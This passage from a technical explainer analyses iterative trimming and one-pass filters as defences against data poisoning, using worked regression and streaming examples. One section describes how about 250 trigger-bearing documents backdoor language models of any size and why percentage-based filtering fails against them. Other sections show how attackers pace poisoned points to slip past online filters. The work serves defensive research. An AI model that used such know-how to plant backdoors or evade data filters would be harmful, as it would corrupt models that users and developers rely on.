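iTrim works well against Flip because Flip produces very large residuals. Suppose instead that each poisoned value in the example above is wrong by 0.2, a fifth of the whole range. That is still almost four times the typical clean residual, so TRIM would rank these examples correctly. But discarding the first 20 lowers the loss by only 0.0007, which is below the threshold, so iTrim stops there and leaves half of the poison in place. A threshold of 0.0001 would avoid this, but in the original example it would make iTrim discard more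 than 80 examples when only 40 were poisoned. Müller and colleagues report that thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 performed about equally well, but they tested them against extreme poison.

For some datasets, the loss curve has no clear bend. If the honest data contains errors of every size, the loss falls smoothly as the discard rate rises. Poison with ordinary residuals leaves no bend either. If there is more poison than the maximum rate allows for, the loss may still be falling steeply at that rate, and the rule then returns no rate.

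### Which clean examples go first

Trimming can disproportionately remove clean examples from small groups, as the earlier two-weight model of a backdoor shows. When only 0.5% of the examples carried the trigger, they had the largest residuals early in training. The calculation doesn't depend on their labels being false. Correctly labeled examples with an equally rare feature that changes the correct answer would have the same residuals, and trimming would remove them first.

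Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much such examples matter. They define the memorisation of example $i$ as

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in training}]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out}].$$

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only if it has trained on that example. Feldman and Zhang looked at images with values near 1 and found a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

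This definition helps explain why ITLM rarely recovers a rare example after dropping it. Because ITLM resets the network before each round, the model that next ranks the dropped example has never trained on it. If the example is highly memorised, such a model usually gets it wrong, so its loss stays high and ITLM leaves it out again.

In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32% of the training images had memorisation values of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, even though some had wrong labels.

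Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which one training image strongly affects the model's accuracy on one test image. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Removing the training images in those pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, cut accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5% overall and from 72.1% to 45.4% on the affected test images. These figures overstate what ordinary trimming would do, because the researchers used the test images to choose which training images to remove. Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates. In MNIST, where the images are handwritten digits and vary much less, they found only 35 pairs.

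Discarding high-loss examples can make a model fail on rare classes. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested Co-teaching, a relative of iterative trimming that trains two networks at once and has each select the low-loss examples in every small batch for the other to learn from. On a seven-class set of skin lesion images with 20% wrong labels, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes early in training. These examples had higher losses than most of the mislabelled examples in the dataset. Co-teaching's accuracy on both classes was zero.

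Overall accuracy was 73.1% with Co-teaching and 80.0% with ordinary training. With 50% wrong labels, Co-teaching did better, at 65.7% compared with 55.4%. Co-teaching was given the true share of wrong labels in each case, so a badly chosen kept fraction does not explain its lower accuracy in the first comparison.

To check whether the uneven class sizes were responsible, Ma and colleagues took a roughly balanced set of tissue images and removed images until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. On the balanced version with 20% wrong labels, Co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class. On the uneven version, it still had higher overall accuracy but did worse on the small classes, which a defender who checks only overall accuracy could easily miss.

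Filters for language-model data have a similar problem. Perplexity, a common score for text, measures a language model's average loss on it. A filter that keeps text with low perplexity tends to keep text that resembles the scoring model's training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists such filters among the steps that remove minority dialects and languages with little written material.

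Some filters remove too much text about certain groups for reasons unrelated to loss. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) audited two word lists and two classifiers on web text. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four, one word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Loss-based trimming might not make the same mistakes, but a similar audit could show which groups it filters out.

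### Can a defender protect rare examples?

*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) proposes following how the model's predictions for each example change over time, rather than relying only on the size of the loss. It reports that this recovers correctly labelled but difficult examples that a loss filter would reject. The method addresses labelling errors, but an attacker could try to design poisoned examples whose predictions follow the same trend as those for difficult clean examples.

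Another approach is to control how much to discard from each class. *DRoP* (2024), a method for shrinking datasets, selects examples at random but keeps more from the classes on which the model is less accurate. *RCAP* (2026) reports that on three image datasets, its class-aware selection gave higher accuracy for the lowest-accuracy group than training on all the data, even after discarding 90% of the examples. The discarded examples came mostly from large classes, which left the classes more balanced. So discarding a lot of data can be harmless or helpful to small groups if the selection protects them.

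Neither method aims to stop poisoning, and class quotas can limit how many poisoned examples are removed. Suppose a class has 2,000 clean examples in a dataset of 100,000, and an attacker adds 1,000 poisoned examples with the same label. Discarding 5% of every class removes at most 150 of them, leaving at least 850, or about 30% of the trimmed class. Trimming by a single ranking of the whole dataset could remove all 1,000, but might also remove many of the class's clean examples.

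Some filters may be unable to avoid the conflict. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a filter designed to stop models from leaking information about individual training examples. On coloured handwritten digits, the filter marked examples from minority groups for removal more often and reduced accuracy on those groups. The effect was stronger for smaller minorities. The paper argues that this is close to unavoidable, because models memorise minority examples more and the filter has to prevent memorisation. Trimming has a different aim, but it also removes examples that the model can't predict from the rest.

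Theoretical results support opposite approaches for different kinds of data. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) analyses a procedure close to one round of trimming. The procedure trains a classifier on all the data, discards the examples it gets wrong and trains again. This improved accuracy in an example with noisy labels, but the data consisted of two simple clusters, so there were no rare subgroups for the procedure to discard.

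In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) studies classification with far more examples than input dimensions. With $P$ examples and $N$ dimensions, the best strategy keeps only the $2N$ hardest examples, and the error then shrinks in proportion to $N/P$ instead of the usual $\sqrt{N/P}$ for losses such as squared error. If $P$ is 10,000 times $N$, these factors are 0.0001 and 0.01. This strategy is nearly the opposite of trimming, and it works because another easy example adds little information when there are already plenty. But a false label can also make an example look hard, so a defender who suspects poisoned data can't simply keep the hardest examples.

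### Running time

Trimming is very fast for small regressions because a linear fit takes little computation and the loop needs few rounds. Jagielski and colleagues report that TRIM took an average of 0.02 seconds on the house price data, compared with 0.33 seconds for RANSAC, 7.86 for Huber regression and 15.69 for RONI.

iTrim multiplies the work by the number of rates it tries. Müller and colleagues tried six rates with up to 20 fits each, or as many as 120 fits per dataset. This took an average of 1.6 minutes on six processor cores. They consider the delay negligible for a dataset that took weeks or years to collect, which is reasonable for datasets of at most 10,000 examples and models of this size.

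Trimming takes more computation with neural networks because each fit is a complete training run. ITLM resets the model, so it can't save time by continuing from the previous one. Ranking adds more computation because the model has to process every example, including those already dropped. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) points out that evaluating the full training set before every epoch, or pass through the data, becomes a problem for large datasets.

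Training a large language model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as calculating the loss on that text. Language models often see each piece of training text about once, so ranking the whole corpus takes about a third as much computation as a training run. If one ordinary run takes 1 unit of computation, then training, ranking and retraining on 95% of the data takes about 2.3 units. Five rounds of ranking and retraining after the first run bring the total to about 7.4 units, and iTrim's 120 fits would take more than 100. Even one extra round is hard to justify when a single run already uses most of the computation available to a developer.

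Stopping the ranking runs early would reduce the computation, as would ranking with a smaller model, although a smaller model may have a high loss on different examples. Retraining only the last layer of a network takes even less computation, but it can miss the examples that trimming is meant to remove. Feldman and Zhang tried this to find memorised examples in CIFAR-100. It cut training time by a factor of 720, but found only 38 examples with memorisation values above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already been trained on all the images and had placed the memorised ones close to others with the same label. If the same happens with poisoned examples, they will also have a low loss when only the last layer is retrained.

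### A constant number of poisoned documents

Discarding a set percentage of examples works particularly poorly for very large text collections. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models. They added documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that the models would produce gibberish whenever they saw the trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

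The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The table shows what happens if a defender discards 1% of the tokens and the ranking is perfect.

| Model size | Training tokens | Contamination rate | Tokens discarded | Clean tokens lost per poisoned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 120 million | about 285 |
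| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 2.6 billion | about 6,200 |

Trimming the same percentage removes the same poison in both cases but discards over 20 times as much clean text for the larger model. iTrim could not use the average loss to find a better rate. Even if every poisoned token had a loss 20 units higher than usual, the average over the larger corpus would rise by only about 0.00003, far too little to produce a visible bend.

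The defender could discard a much smaller share, but the ranking would then have to be extremely accurate. If clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones on average, the larger corpus contains about 155 million documents. Discarding 0.001% removes about 1,550, and nearly all of the poisoned documents would have to be among them. That might work for this attack, because random gibberish is hard to predict, although the web also contains plenty of harmless garbled text. It is less likely to work for another backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, which makes a model switch from English to German, because ordinary German text need not have a high loss. The success of that attack also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues did not test trimming against either attack.

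These results imply that the number of poisoned documents a filter misses is more informative than the percentage it removes. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents and a filter removes 75% of them, 250 remain, which was enough for the attack to succeed in these experiments.

In *Phantom Transfer*, by contrast, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples. The bias in that attack has no trigger, which may explain the difference. Clean answers can dilute such a bias, whereas clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger and so does little to teach the model a different response to it.

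Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a trained model with a smaller dataset. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But trimming is much more practical at this scale. If 250 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, ε is 2.5%, and a defender who discards 5% loses one clean example for each poisoned one removed, provided that the poisoned examples have the highest losses. Each refit also takes far less computation than training the original model.

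## Why robustness from cleaning a dataset does not carry over to a stream

Iterative trimming and one-pass filters both discard examples that look wrong. But trimming has six advantages that come from working on a complete dataset, and a learner that sees each example only once loses all of them:

1. Trimming ranks each example against the whole dataset.
2. It can reverse its earlier decisions, and refitting erases the influence of a dropped example.
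3. It can rely on a limit on the contamination rate of the whole dataset, which a short stretch of a stream can exceed.
4. It judges early and late examples by the same model.
5. It can usually assume that the relation to be learned stays the same.
6. Only its final model has to be good.

An online learner can recover some of these advantages by storing recent examples in a buffer, retraining from time to time, or starting from trusted data.

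### The same forty points, online and in batch

Suppose an online learner fits $y = wx$ and has already reached the correct value, $w = 1$. Its filter accepts an example if the residual is at most 0.5 in size. For each accepted example, the learner takes a gradient step on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.01:

$$w \leftarrow w - 0.01\,(wx - y)\,x.$$

An attacker sends forty poisoned points in a row, all at $x = 5$, and sets each recorded value 0.5 below the model's current prediction. The first point is (5, 4.5). Its residual is 0.5, so the filter accepts it, and $w$ falls by 0.01 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.025. The model now predicts 4.875 at $x = 5$, so the attacker's second point is (5, 4.375), and $w$ falls by another 0.025. After forty points $w$ is 0, and the filter has not rejected any of them.

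The clean points all lie on the line $y = x$, with $x$ equal to 1, 2, 3 or 4. As $w$ falls, the filter begins to reject them.

| Poisoned points so far | w | Clean points that would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | x = 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | 0.850 | x = 1, 2, 3 |
| 7 | 0.825 | x = 1, 2 |
| 11 | 0.725 | x = 1 |
| 21 | 0.475 | none |
| 40 | 0.000 | none |

After 21 poisoned points, no clean point can pass, so the learner never recovers, even if the rest of the stream is clean.

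Now put the same forty points in a dataset with 400 clean ones, 100 at each value of $x$, and let iterative trimming keep 400 of the 440. The fit to all the points is

$$w = \frac{3000 + 412.5}{3000 + 1000} = 0.853.$$

Under this fit, the clean points at $x = 4$ have residuals of 0.59. Thirty-three poisoned points have larger residuals, so trimming drops them and seven of the clean points at $x = 4$. The refit gives $w = 0.990$. Residuals are now at most 0.04 for clean points and at least 0.45 for poisoned points. The next round drops all forty poisoned points, restores the seven clean ones and returns $w = 1$.

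The example is simplified in ways that favour each side. The clean points have no noise, so the online learner cannot accept a clean point that happens to fall near its wrong predictions. The example also has no clean points with $x$ below 0.5. Such points would pass the filter even at $w = 0$, but recovery through them would be slow. It would take about 430 of them at $x = 0.4$ to raise $w$ to 0.5, where clean points at $x = 1$ start to pass again. The attacker also knows the current model exactly and can send forty points without interruption.

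The comparison shows that poison can pass a filter one point at a time and still be easy to find in the complete dataset. It doesn't show that batch trimming is safe, because trimming is given the number of poisoned points and the attacker designed those points to defeat a different defence. Forty poisoned points at (50, 0) would make trimming drop forty clean points and settle at $w = 0.023$.

### Ranking against the whole dataset

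Every poisoned point has a residual of 0.5 against the online learner's current model when it arrives, but the residuals range from 0.5 to 5.375 when measured from the correct line. The filter can't detect this difference because it compares each point with a model that earlier poisoned points have already moved.

Seetharaman, Malaviya and colleagues (2021) note in *Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning* that work on defences has mostly assumed that all the data is available for analysis. They add that someone attacking an online learner can observe the effect of each poisoned example and adjust the next one. The forty-point attack depends on such adjustment.

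A learner doesn't need the whole stream to rank examples, though. Suppose it stores its last 100 arrivals, made up of the 40 poisoned points and 60 clean ones, 15 at each value of $x$. If it runs iterative trimming on this buffer and keeps 60 points, it removes all the poison in five rounds and returns to $w = 1$.

The buffer must include the points that the filter rejected, because a learner that stored only accepted points would have no clean points from after the attack. If its buffer had room for only forty points, all of them would be poisoned.

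Storing past scores takes less memory than storing past examples. The method in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (Van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021) keeps a list of the largest gradients so far and compares each new gradient with it. Each example is therefore compared only with earlier ones, even though later ones might show that it is an outlier. If ordinary noise had often produced gradients as large as those of the forty poisoned points, the comparison would not flag any of them.

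### Reversing decisions and erasing influence

In the batch example, the first ranking kept seven poisoned points and dropped seven clean ones. The second ranking corrected all 14 mistakes. After the refit, the poisoned points had no effect on $w$, because least squares calculates $w$ only from the points it is given.

By contrast, *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) points out that changing one example in online learning influences every later model. A filter that became stricter after the twentieth poisoned point could block the remaining twenty, but $w$ would still be 0.5.

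Van Erven and colleagues also warn that a few extreme outliers can slow learning from all later data, because many online learners reduce their step size after large gradients. In one of their proofs, they have to assume that a single accepted outlier makes the learner useless for the rest of the stream.

This is often too pessimistic, because later clean examples can undo the damage. In the example, each accepted clean point multiplies the error in $w$ by $1 - 0.01x^2$. If the attacker stops after five poisoned points, $w$ is 0.875 and every clean point still passes. Another 28 clean points, seven at each value of $x$, bring $w$ back to about 0.99.

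How well this works depends on the task. Wang and colleagues compare two tasks in which the attacker can add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. The first has a single feature, and any clean example contains all the information the learner needs. The attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. The second has 10,000 features, and each clean example provides information about only one of them. The attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples with probability above 99%.

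Clean examples can correct the model only if they pass the filter, and after the forty-point attack the filter rejects them. Periodic retraining is a more reliable way to recover. If the learner has stored all 440 points, it can run iterative trimming on them and replace $w = 0$ with $w = 1$.

For this simple model, it can even remove a stored point without refitting from the beginning, because it keeps the running totals $\sum xy$ and $\sum x^2$, whose ratio is the least-squares value of $w$. To remove (5, 4.5), it subtracts 22.5 from the first total and 25 from the second. A neural network has no such totals, so removing an example's effect exactly generally requires retraining without it.

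### A limit on the corrupted share

Jagielski and colleagues require clean examples to outnumber poisoned ones only in the dataset as a whole. The forty poisoned points make up 9% of the dataset in the example, and would make up 0.04% of a stream of 100,000. But while the attack lasts, every point the learner receives is poisoned.

The spacing of the poisoned points therefore matters a great deal online, whereas order makes no difference to batch trimming. Suppose the attacker still places each point 0.5 below the current prediction, but ten clean points arrive between one poisoned point and the next. The clean points undo most of each poisoned point's effect, and $w$ stays above 0.95. With only two clean points in each gap (alternately at $x = 1$ and 2, and at $x = 3$ and 4), the filter rejects its first clean point after 11 poisoned ones. By the fortieth poisoned point, $w$ has fallen to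 0.19 and no clean point can pass the filter.

A buffer helps only if it is long enough to dilute a burst of poisoned points and the fraction kept is small enough for the most heavily poisoned stretch of the stream. A defender who knows that 9% of the stream is poisoned might keep 91 of every 100 buffered points. If 40 of those 100 are poisoned, at least 31 poisoned points remain. Keeping only 60 would allow trimming to remove all 40, but it would discard 40 clean points from every buffer that contains no poison.

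The premise also depends on the attacker being able to choose when to attack. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, show that much changes when the timing is random. In their setting, each recorded value has the same probability, below one half, of being corrupt. The attacker chooses the false values and can choose the features of each new example based on everything that has happened so far.

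For linear regression, their online algorithm limits the average squared error in predicting the clean values to the order of

$$\sigma^2\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

in a long enough stream, where σ is the typical size of the noise. The bound doesn't grow with the range of the true values. If each point were poisoned at random with a probability of 1/11, the chance that any given run of forty would be entirely poisoned is less than one in $10^{41}$.

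Chen and colleagues also prove that this guarantee is impossible if the attacker can choose which values to corrupt, even when the algorithm has the complete dataset. In their counterexample, as in the earlier one with eight points at the origin, the attacker corrupts the only examples that contain information about the slope. So unless the features are assumed to be well spread, a defender is vulnerable to well-chosen corruption in a batch as well as in a stream.

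In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) obtain a similar result for a simpler system. Their detector stores the average position of past examples and accepts anything within a radius $r$ of it. The attacker places each poisoned point at the edge of this region to drag the centre in a chosen direction, much as the forty points drag $w$. If each arrival is poisoned independently with probability $\nu$, and the detector learns from every clean example, the expected shift never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, however long the attack lasts. At $\nu = 5\%$, this limit is about 0.053 radii. The bound does not cover a planned burst of poisoned points, because it assumes that each arrival is poisoned independently.

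Without such assumptions, the damage can depend on the number of outliers as well as their share. Van Erven and colleagues prove that the extra loss must, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the number of outliers. The bound in *LEARN* (2024) for a target that changes over time also grows in proportion to this number.

### One model for early and late examples

The online learner scores the first poisoned point with a model that has $w = 1$ and the last with a model that has $w = 0.025$. Both points have a residual of 0.5, although the last is more than ten times as far from the correct line. The clean point (3, 3) passes before the attack and fails after it. By contrast, one model scores the whole dataset in each round of batch trimming, so identical examples have identical residuals.

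The defender can restore this consistency by training a model on a clean reference set, freezing it, and using it to filter the examples for a second model that continues to learn. With $w = 1$, the frozen filter still accepts the attacker's first point, (5, 4.5), but rejects the second, (5, 4.375), which has a residual of 0.625.

The attacker must now keep every poisoned point within 0.5 of the correct line. If $x$ must be between 1 and 5, no number of such points can push the learning model below $w = 0.5$. Getting close to that limit takes many points at (1, 0.5), because each closes only 1% of the remaining gap. Every clean point still passes, so the model can recover when the attack ends. The clean class centres in Wang and colleagues' filters serve the same purpose.

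Seetharaman and colleagues criticise an earlier defence for needing a trusted dataset, which they call unrealistic and open to tampering. But their own defence starts with a slab filter calculated from data collected before the stream begins. Any filter that attackers can't move needs some initial data like this, and someone has to check it.

Kloft and Laskov also consider a detector that keeps updating but returns to a saved safe state if it rejects too many legitimate examples. In the forty-point attack, this rule could trigger a return after the sixth poisoned point, when the filter would start to reject clean points at $x = 4$. No clean points arrive during the attack, so the defender would need some known clean points to test the filter with.

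### When the true relation changes

**Concept drift** is a real change over time in the relation the model is meant to learn. Suppose there is no attack, but the true relation changes from $y = x$ to $y = 2x$. The next correct points are (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8). With $w = 1$, their residuals are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the filter rejects them all. The model never updates, so its predictions remain half of what they should be, and the same happens with a frozen filter.

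Batch trimming also handles drift badly. In a dataset with 400 points from the old relation and 40 from the new one, ten at each value of $x$, the first fit is $w = 1.09$. Trimming then drops all 40 new points and returns $w = 1$. But assuming one fixed relation is often reasonable for a dataset collected over a short period, and much less so for a stream that runs for years.

The online filter can accept a gradual change. If the true slope rises steadily from 1 to 2 over 200 arrivals, the model tracks it closely enough that the filter accepts every point. The forty poisoned points also pass, because each requires only a small change to the current model. The filter in this example therefore accepts slow poisoning, even though it rejects a legitimate change that happens suddenly.

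Retraining on a buffer of recent points lets the model adapt to sudden changes too. Suppose the learner stores the last 440 points and uses trimming to keep 400 of them. After the relation changes to $y = 2x$, trimming drops only new points while they are the minority, and only old points once more than 220 new ones have arrived. After 400 new points, the buffer holds only 40 old ones. Trimming removes them all and returns $w = 2$. But an attacker who sends 400 false points on the line $y = 2x$ gets the same result.

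A longer memory makes such an attack harder, but it also slows down adaptation. Kloft and Laskov calculate the size of this effect for their detector. If it starts with $n$ points and its memory stays at that size, $i$ well-placed poisoned points move the centre by $i/n$ radii. If it remembers everything, the shift is at most

$$\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, moving the centre by three radii takes 3,000 poisoned points in the first case and at least 19,000 in the second. But legitimate new data also has less and less effect on a detector that never forgets. Kloft and Laskov point out that this defeats the main purpose of online learning, which is to adjust to changing conditions.

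### Drift or attack?

Suppose the model has $w = 1$ and the point (3, 6) arrives. It could be a measurement error, the first sign of a real change to $y = 2x$, or the first step of an attack meant to teach the model that relation. Bayes' rule shows how far the point can help to distinguish an attack from drift:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{drift}\mid x,y)} = \frac{P(x,y\mid\text{attack})}{P(x,y\mid\text{drift})}\times\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{drift})}.$$

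The attacker can send exactly the points that a real change would produce. The first ratio on the right is then 1, so seeing the point doesn't change the odds of an attack. More points of the same kind don't change the odds either, because each multiplies them by 1.

More data helps rule out an isolated error. *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) gives the example of a probe that measures rock as it descends a borehole. The readings change abruptly when the probe enters a new layer, but it also malfunctions for short periods and records very low values. Engineers want to detect new layers immediately so they can adjust the drill, which makes it difficult to clean the data first.

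Fearnhead and Rigaill divide the readings into segments. Their method minimizes a total loss that includes a penalty β for each new segment, and it caps the loss of any single reading at $K$. Treating a few strange readings as outliers can then add less to the total than starting a new segment for them, so the method finds only segments longer than $\beta/K$ readings. With β = 20 and $K$ = 2, for example, a change has to last for more than ten readings. The method treats shorter real changes as outliers, and it can mistake a longer run of similar outliers for a real change. An attacker who can send eleven consistent points may therefore get past this test.

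*Separating an Outlier from a Change* (Sargun and Koksal, 2019) compares recent data with the most likely way the old distribution would produce a false alarm. The method uses the pattern of the deviation as well as its size, but it tests for deviations that arise by chance. Poisoned points that copy a real change would also copy its pattern.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) argue in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that existing drift detectors can't distinguish real drift from an attack, because the detectors measure how much new data differs from old data without examining its content. Outlier detection may catch scattered poisoned examples, but not a group that forms a consistent false pattern. Rejecting all unfamiliar data would prevent the learner from adapting to real changes.

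Real drift should become more common as the stream continues, while attacks may come and go and usually make up a small share of the data. One suggestion is that a defender might use this difference to tell them apart. This could help against a brief attack, but the defender has to wait to see whether the change lasts. If the change is real, the model makes poor predictions in the meantime. An attacker with enough poisoned data can also continue for longer.

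The defender may therefore need information from outside the stream, such as a measurement of the true value at $x = 3$ or a check on whether the unusual points all come from one account. Collecting it takes time and money, and Korycki and Krawczyk warn that attackers can exploit this with poisoned examples that look like useful evidence of a new pattern, so that the learner spends its limited budget for expert labels on them. Even if the expert recognises every one as false, less money is left for checking real changes.

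### Judging only the final model

A batch learner can go through several bad models without harm, because nobody uses them. The model with $w = 0.853$ in the batch example was replaced at the next refit. An online learner often has to make predictions while it learns, so its temporary errors affect people.

Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two goals for an attacker. If $f(w_t)$ measures the harm done by the model at time $t$, one attacker tries to maximise $f(w_T)$, the harm done by the final model. The other tries to maximise the total over the whole stream,

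$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t).$$

Suppose the forty poisoned points arrive first, followed by the 400 clean ones, and the learner then retrains with iterative trimming. The final model is perfect, but the online model predicted 0 for each of the 400 clean points as they arrived, with squared errors that add up to 3,000. If the learner had retrained after the first 100 clean points, the total would have been 750. Retraining more often therefore limits the damage, but only if the buffer already contains enough clean points for trimming to remove the poisoned ones.

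With some streams, only the final model needs protection. A company might use an online algorithm because its dataset is too large to process at once, and release the model only when training ends. This fully restores the last of the six advantages. If the company has stored the data, it can also recheck the data before release.

For models in continuous use, Wang and Chaudhuri suggest predicting with an average of the models from the second half of the stream so far, so that no prediction depends heavily on a few examples. If the forty poisoned points arrive after 400 clean ones, this average is still about 0.91 when the attack ends, which gives the defender time to respond. But the underlying model stays at 0, and after another 440 arrivals the average is 0 too.

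Another option is to hold new examples back and update the public model only after trimming a full buffer. Users would then never see the model at $w = 0$. But with a buffer of 440 points, the public model could be up to 440 arrivals out of date even when nobody is attacking it. After a sudden change, it could be out of date for even longer if trimming mistakes the first correct points for poison.

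## What attacks on streaming learners have shown

Experiments on streams show that attackers do more damage when they account for the order in which a model learns from examples, and that some simple filters hold up well. Most of these studies test one-pass filters or other simple safeguards, so they are only indirect evidence about iterative trimming. The closest to a direct test is a 2009 study of a network monitor that discards anomalies and refits every week.

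### Two kinds of attacker

Wang and Chaudhuri named the two goals described earlier. A **semi-online** attacker wants to spoil only the final model, while a **fully online** attacker wants the model to do badly throughout the stream. In their 2018 experiments, both attackers knew the whole stream in advance and could change a limited number of its examples.

A year later, Wang and colleagues made the fully online attacker more realistic. In their definitions, shown in the table, the attacker inserts new examples instead of changing existing ones.

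| | Semi-online attacker | Fully online attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | the whole clean stream | the stream so far |
| Can insert poison | anywhere | only at positions fixed in advance |
| Tries to | control the final model | raise the loss on clean examples throughout |

Both attackers also know the learning algorithm and the filter.

### Where in the stream to attack

Wang and Chaudhuri tested three attacks that take account of the order of the examples. One repeatedly changes whichever example has the most influence on the attacker's goal. Another looks for the best series of consecutive examples to change. The third, Teach-and-Reinforce, changes some examples at the start to teach the model something false, then changes others at regular intervals so that the model doesn't unlearn it.

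The researchers ran these attacks on streams of 400 examples from four datasets: two kinds of handwritten digit, two kinds of footwear, spam, and an artificial set with two features. The attacks were highly effective on all but the artificial data. They did more damage than flipping labels or inserting poisoned examples from a batch-learning attack at random positions in the stream.

The best point in the stream to attack depended on how the learner's step size changed. If the step size shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, the hundredth example moves the model only a hundredth as far as the first would with the same gradient, so attackers did best by changing the earliest examples. With a constant or slowly shrinking step size, a semi-online attacker did best near the end of the stream, where later clean examples could not undo the damage. A fully online attacker usually did better by starting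 early, and Teach-and-Reinforce was the most effective fully online attack overall.

Learners whose step sizes shrank rapidly were the most vulnerable, probably because their models depend heavily on a few early examples. Attacking the final model was also easier than attacking the whole sequence of models. Exact least-squares trimming, which gives the same result regardless of the order of the examples, has neither weakness.

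### How quickly poison can move a filtered model

Wang and colleagues then asked how much a filter slows the attacker down. Their learner is a logistic regression classifier with labels of +1 and −1, which online gradient descent updates as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\eta\,y_t x_t}{1+\exp(y_t\,\theta_t^\top x_t)}.$$

Each example moves the parameters in the direction of $y_t x_t$, so an attacker who wants the model to reach a target $\theta^\star$ can send an example with the label +1 whose features point from the current parameters towards $\theta^\star$.

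If the only filter is a limit on the size of $x$, this simple attack works very quickly. Each poisoned example closes at least a fixed share of the remaining distance, so the number that the attacker needs to get within a distance δ of the target is at most about

$$C\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta^\star\rVert}{\delta},$$

where $C$ depends mainly on the size limit and the learning rate. If each example closes 10% of the gap, for instance, 22 examples cut it to a tenth and 44 cut it to a hundredth. A stricter size limit makes $C$ larger, but it also rejects more clean examples.

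A filter that the defender calculates from clean data can make an attacker's target unreachable. For example, the earlier slab filter, with class centres at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and a threshold of 6, accepts a positive example only if its first feature is between 0.5 and 3.5, and a negative example only if it is between −3.5 and −0.5. In both cases the first entry of $yx$ is positive, so every accepted example raises the model's first weight. An attacker therefore can't push that weight below its starting value with any number of examples.

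With a threshold of 10, the filter also accepts positive examples whose first feature is −0.5, and these lower the weight. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of examples the attacker needs is then logarithmic again. The sphere filter has similar limits, because the simple attack succeeds quickly if the region the filter accepts around either class centre extends past the origin.

The proof that a target is unreachable doesn't rule out other kinds of damage. In the slab example, the filter ignores the second feature, so an attacker can raise the second weight by sending positive examples at (2, 5). If the clean examples vary in that feature, the model may then misclassify some of them.

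Another defence is to prevent attackers from labelling the examples they submit. Wang and colleagues show that this can stop an attack, slow it down or make no difference, depending on which examples the labeller marks as positive or negative.

They also give a case with a single weight in which more extreme poison works more slowly. The weight starts at 0.5, the attacker wants to move it to 1, and the learning rate is 1. One positive example at $x=1.63$ is enough. An attacker limited to examples at $x=10$ needs at least 8, and one limited to $x=20$ needs at least 551. The model already classifies these extreme examples correctly and with great confidence, so each one barely changes the weight. In least squares, by contrast, extreme feature values made poison more dangerous.

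### Semi-online attacks on four datasets

Wang and colleagues tested this theory by trying to turn each model into its exact opposite, which would reverse every prediction. They added all the poison at the end of the stream.

| Dataset | Features | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnoses | 9 | 400 | 80 | 16.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |
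| MNIST ones and sevens | 784 | 8,000 | 100 | 1.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST bags and sandals | 784 | 8,000 | 100 | 1.2% |

The three attacks designed for online learning came close to reversing the model in most cases when the filters were loose, but none of them worked when the slab or sphere filter was strict enough. The attacks didn't always start to fail at the threshold the theory predicted, partly because an attack that is guaranteed to succeed eventually can still need more examples than the attacker has.

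The slab filter was potentially the strongest defense because it could make the target unreachable while still accepting 70% to 80% of clean examples. The size limit was the weakest because, according to the theory, it can only slow an attack down.

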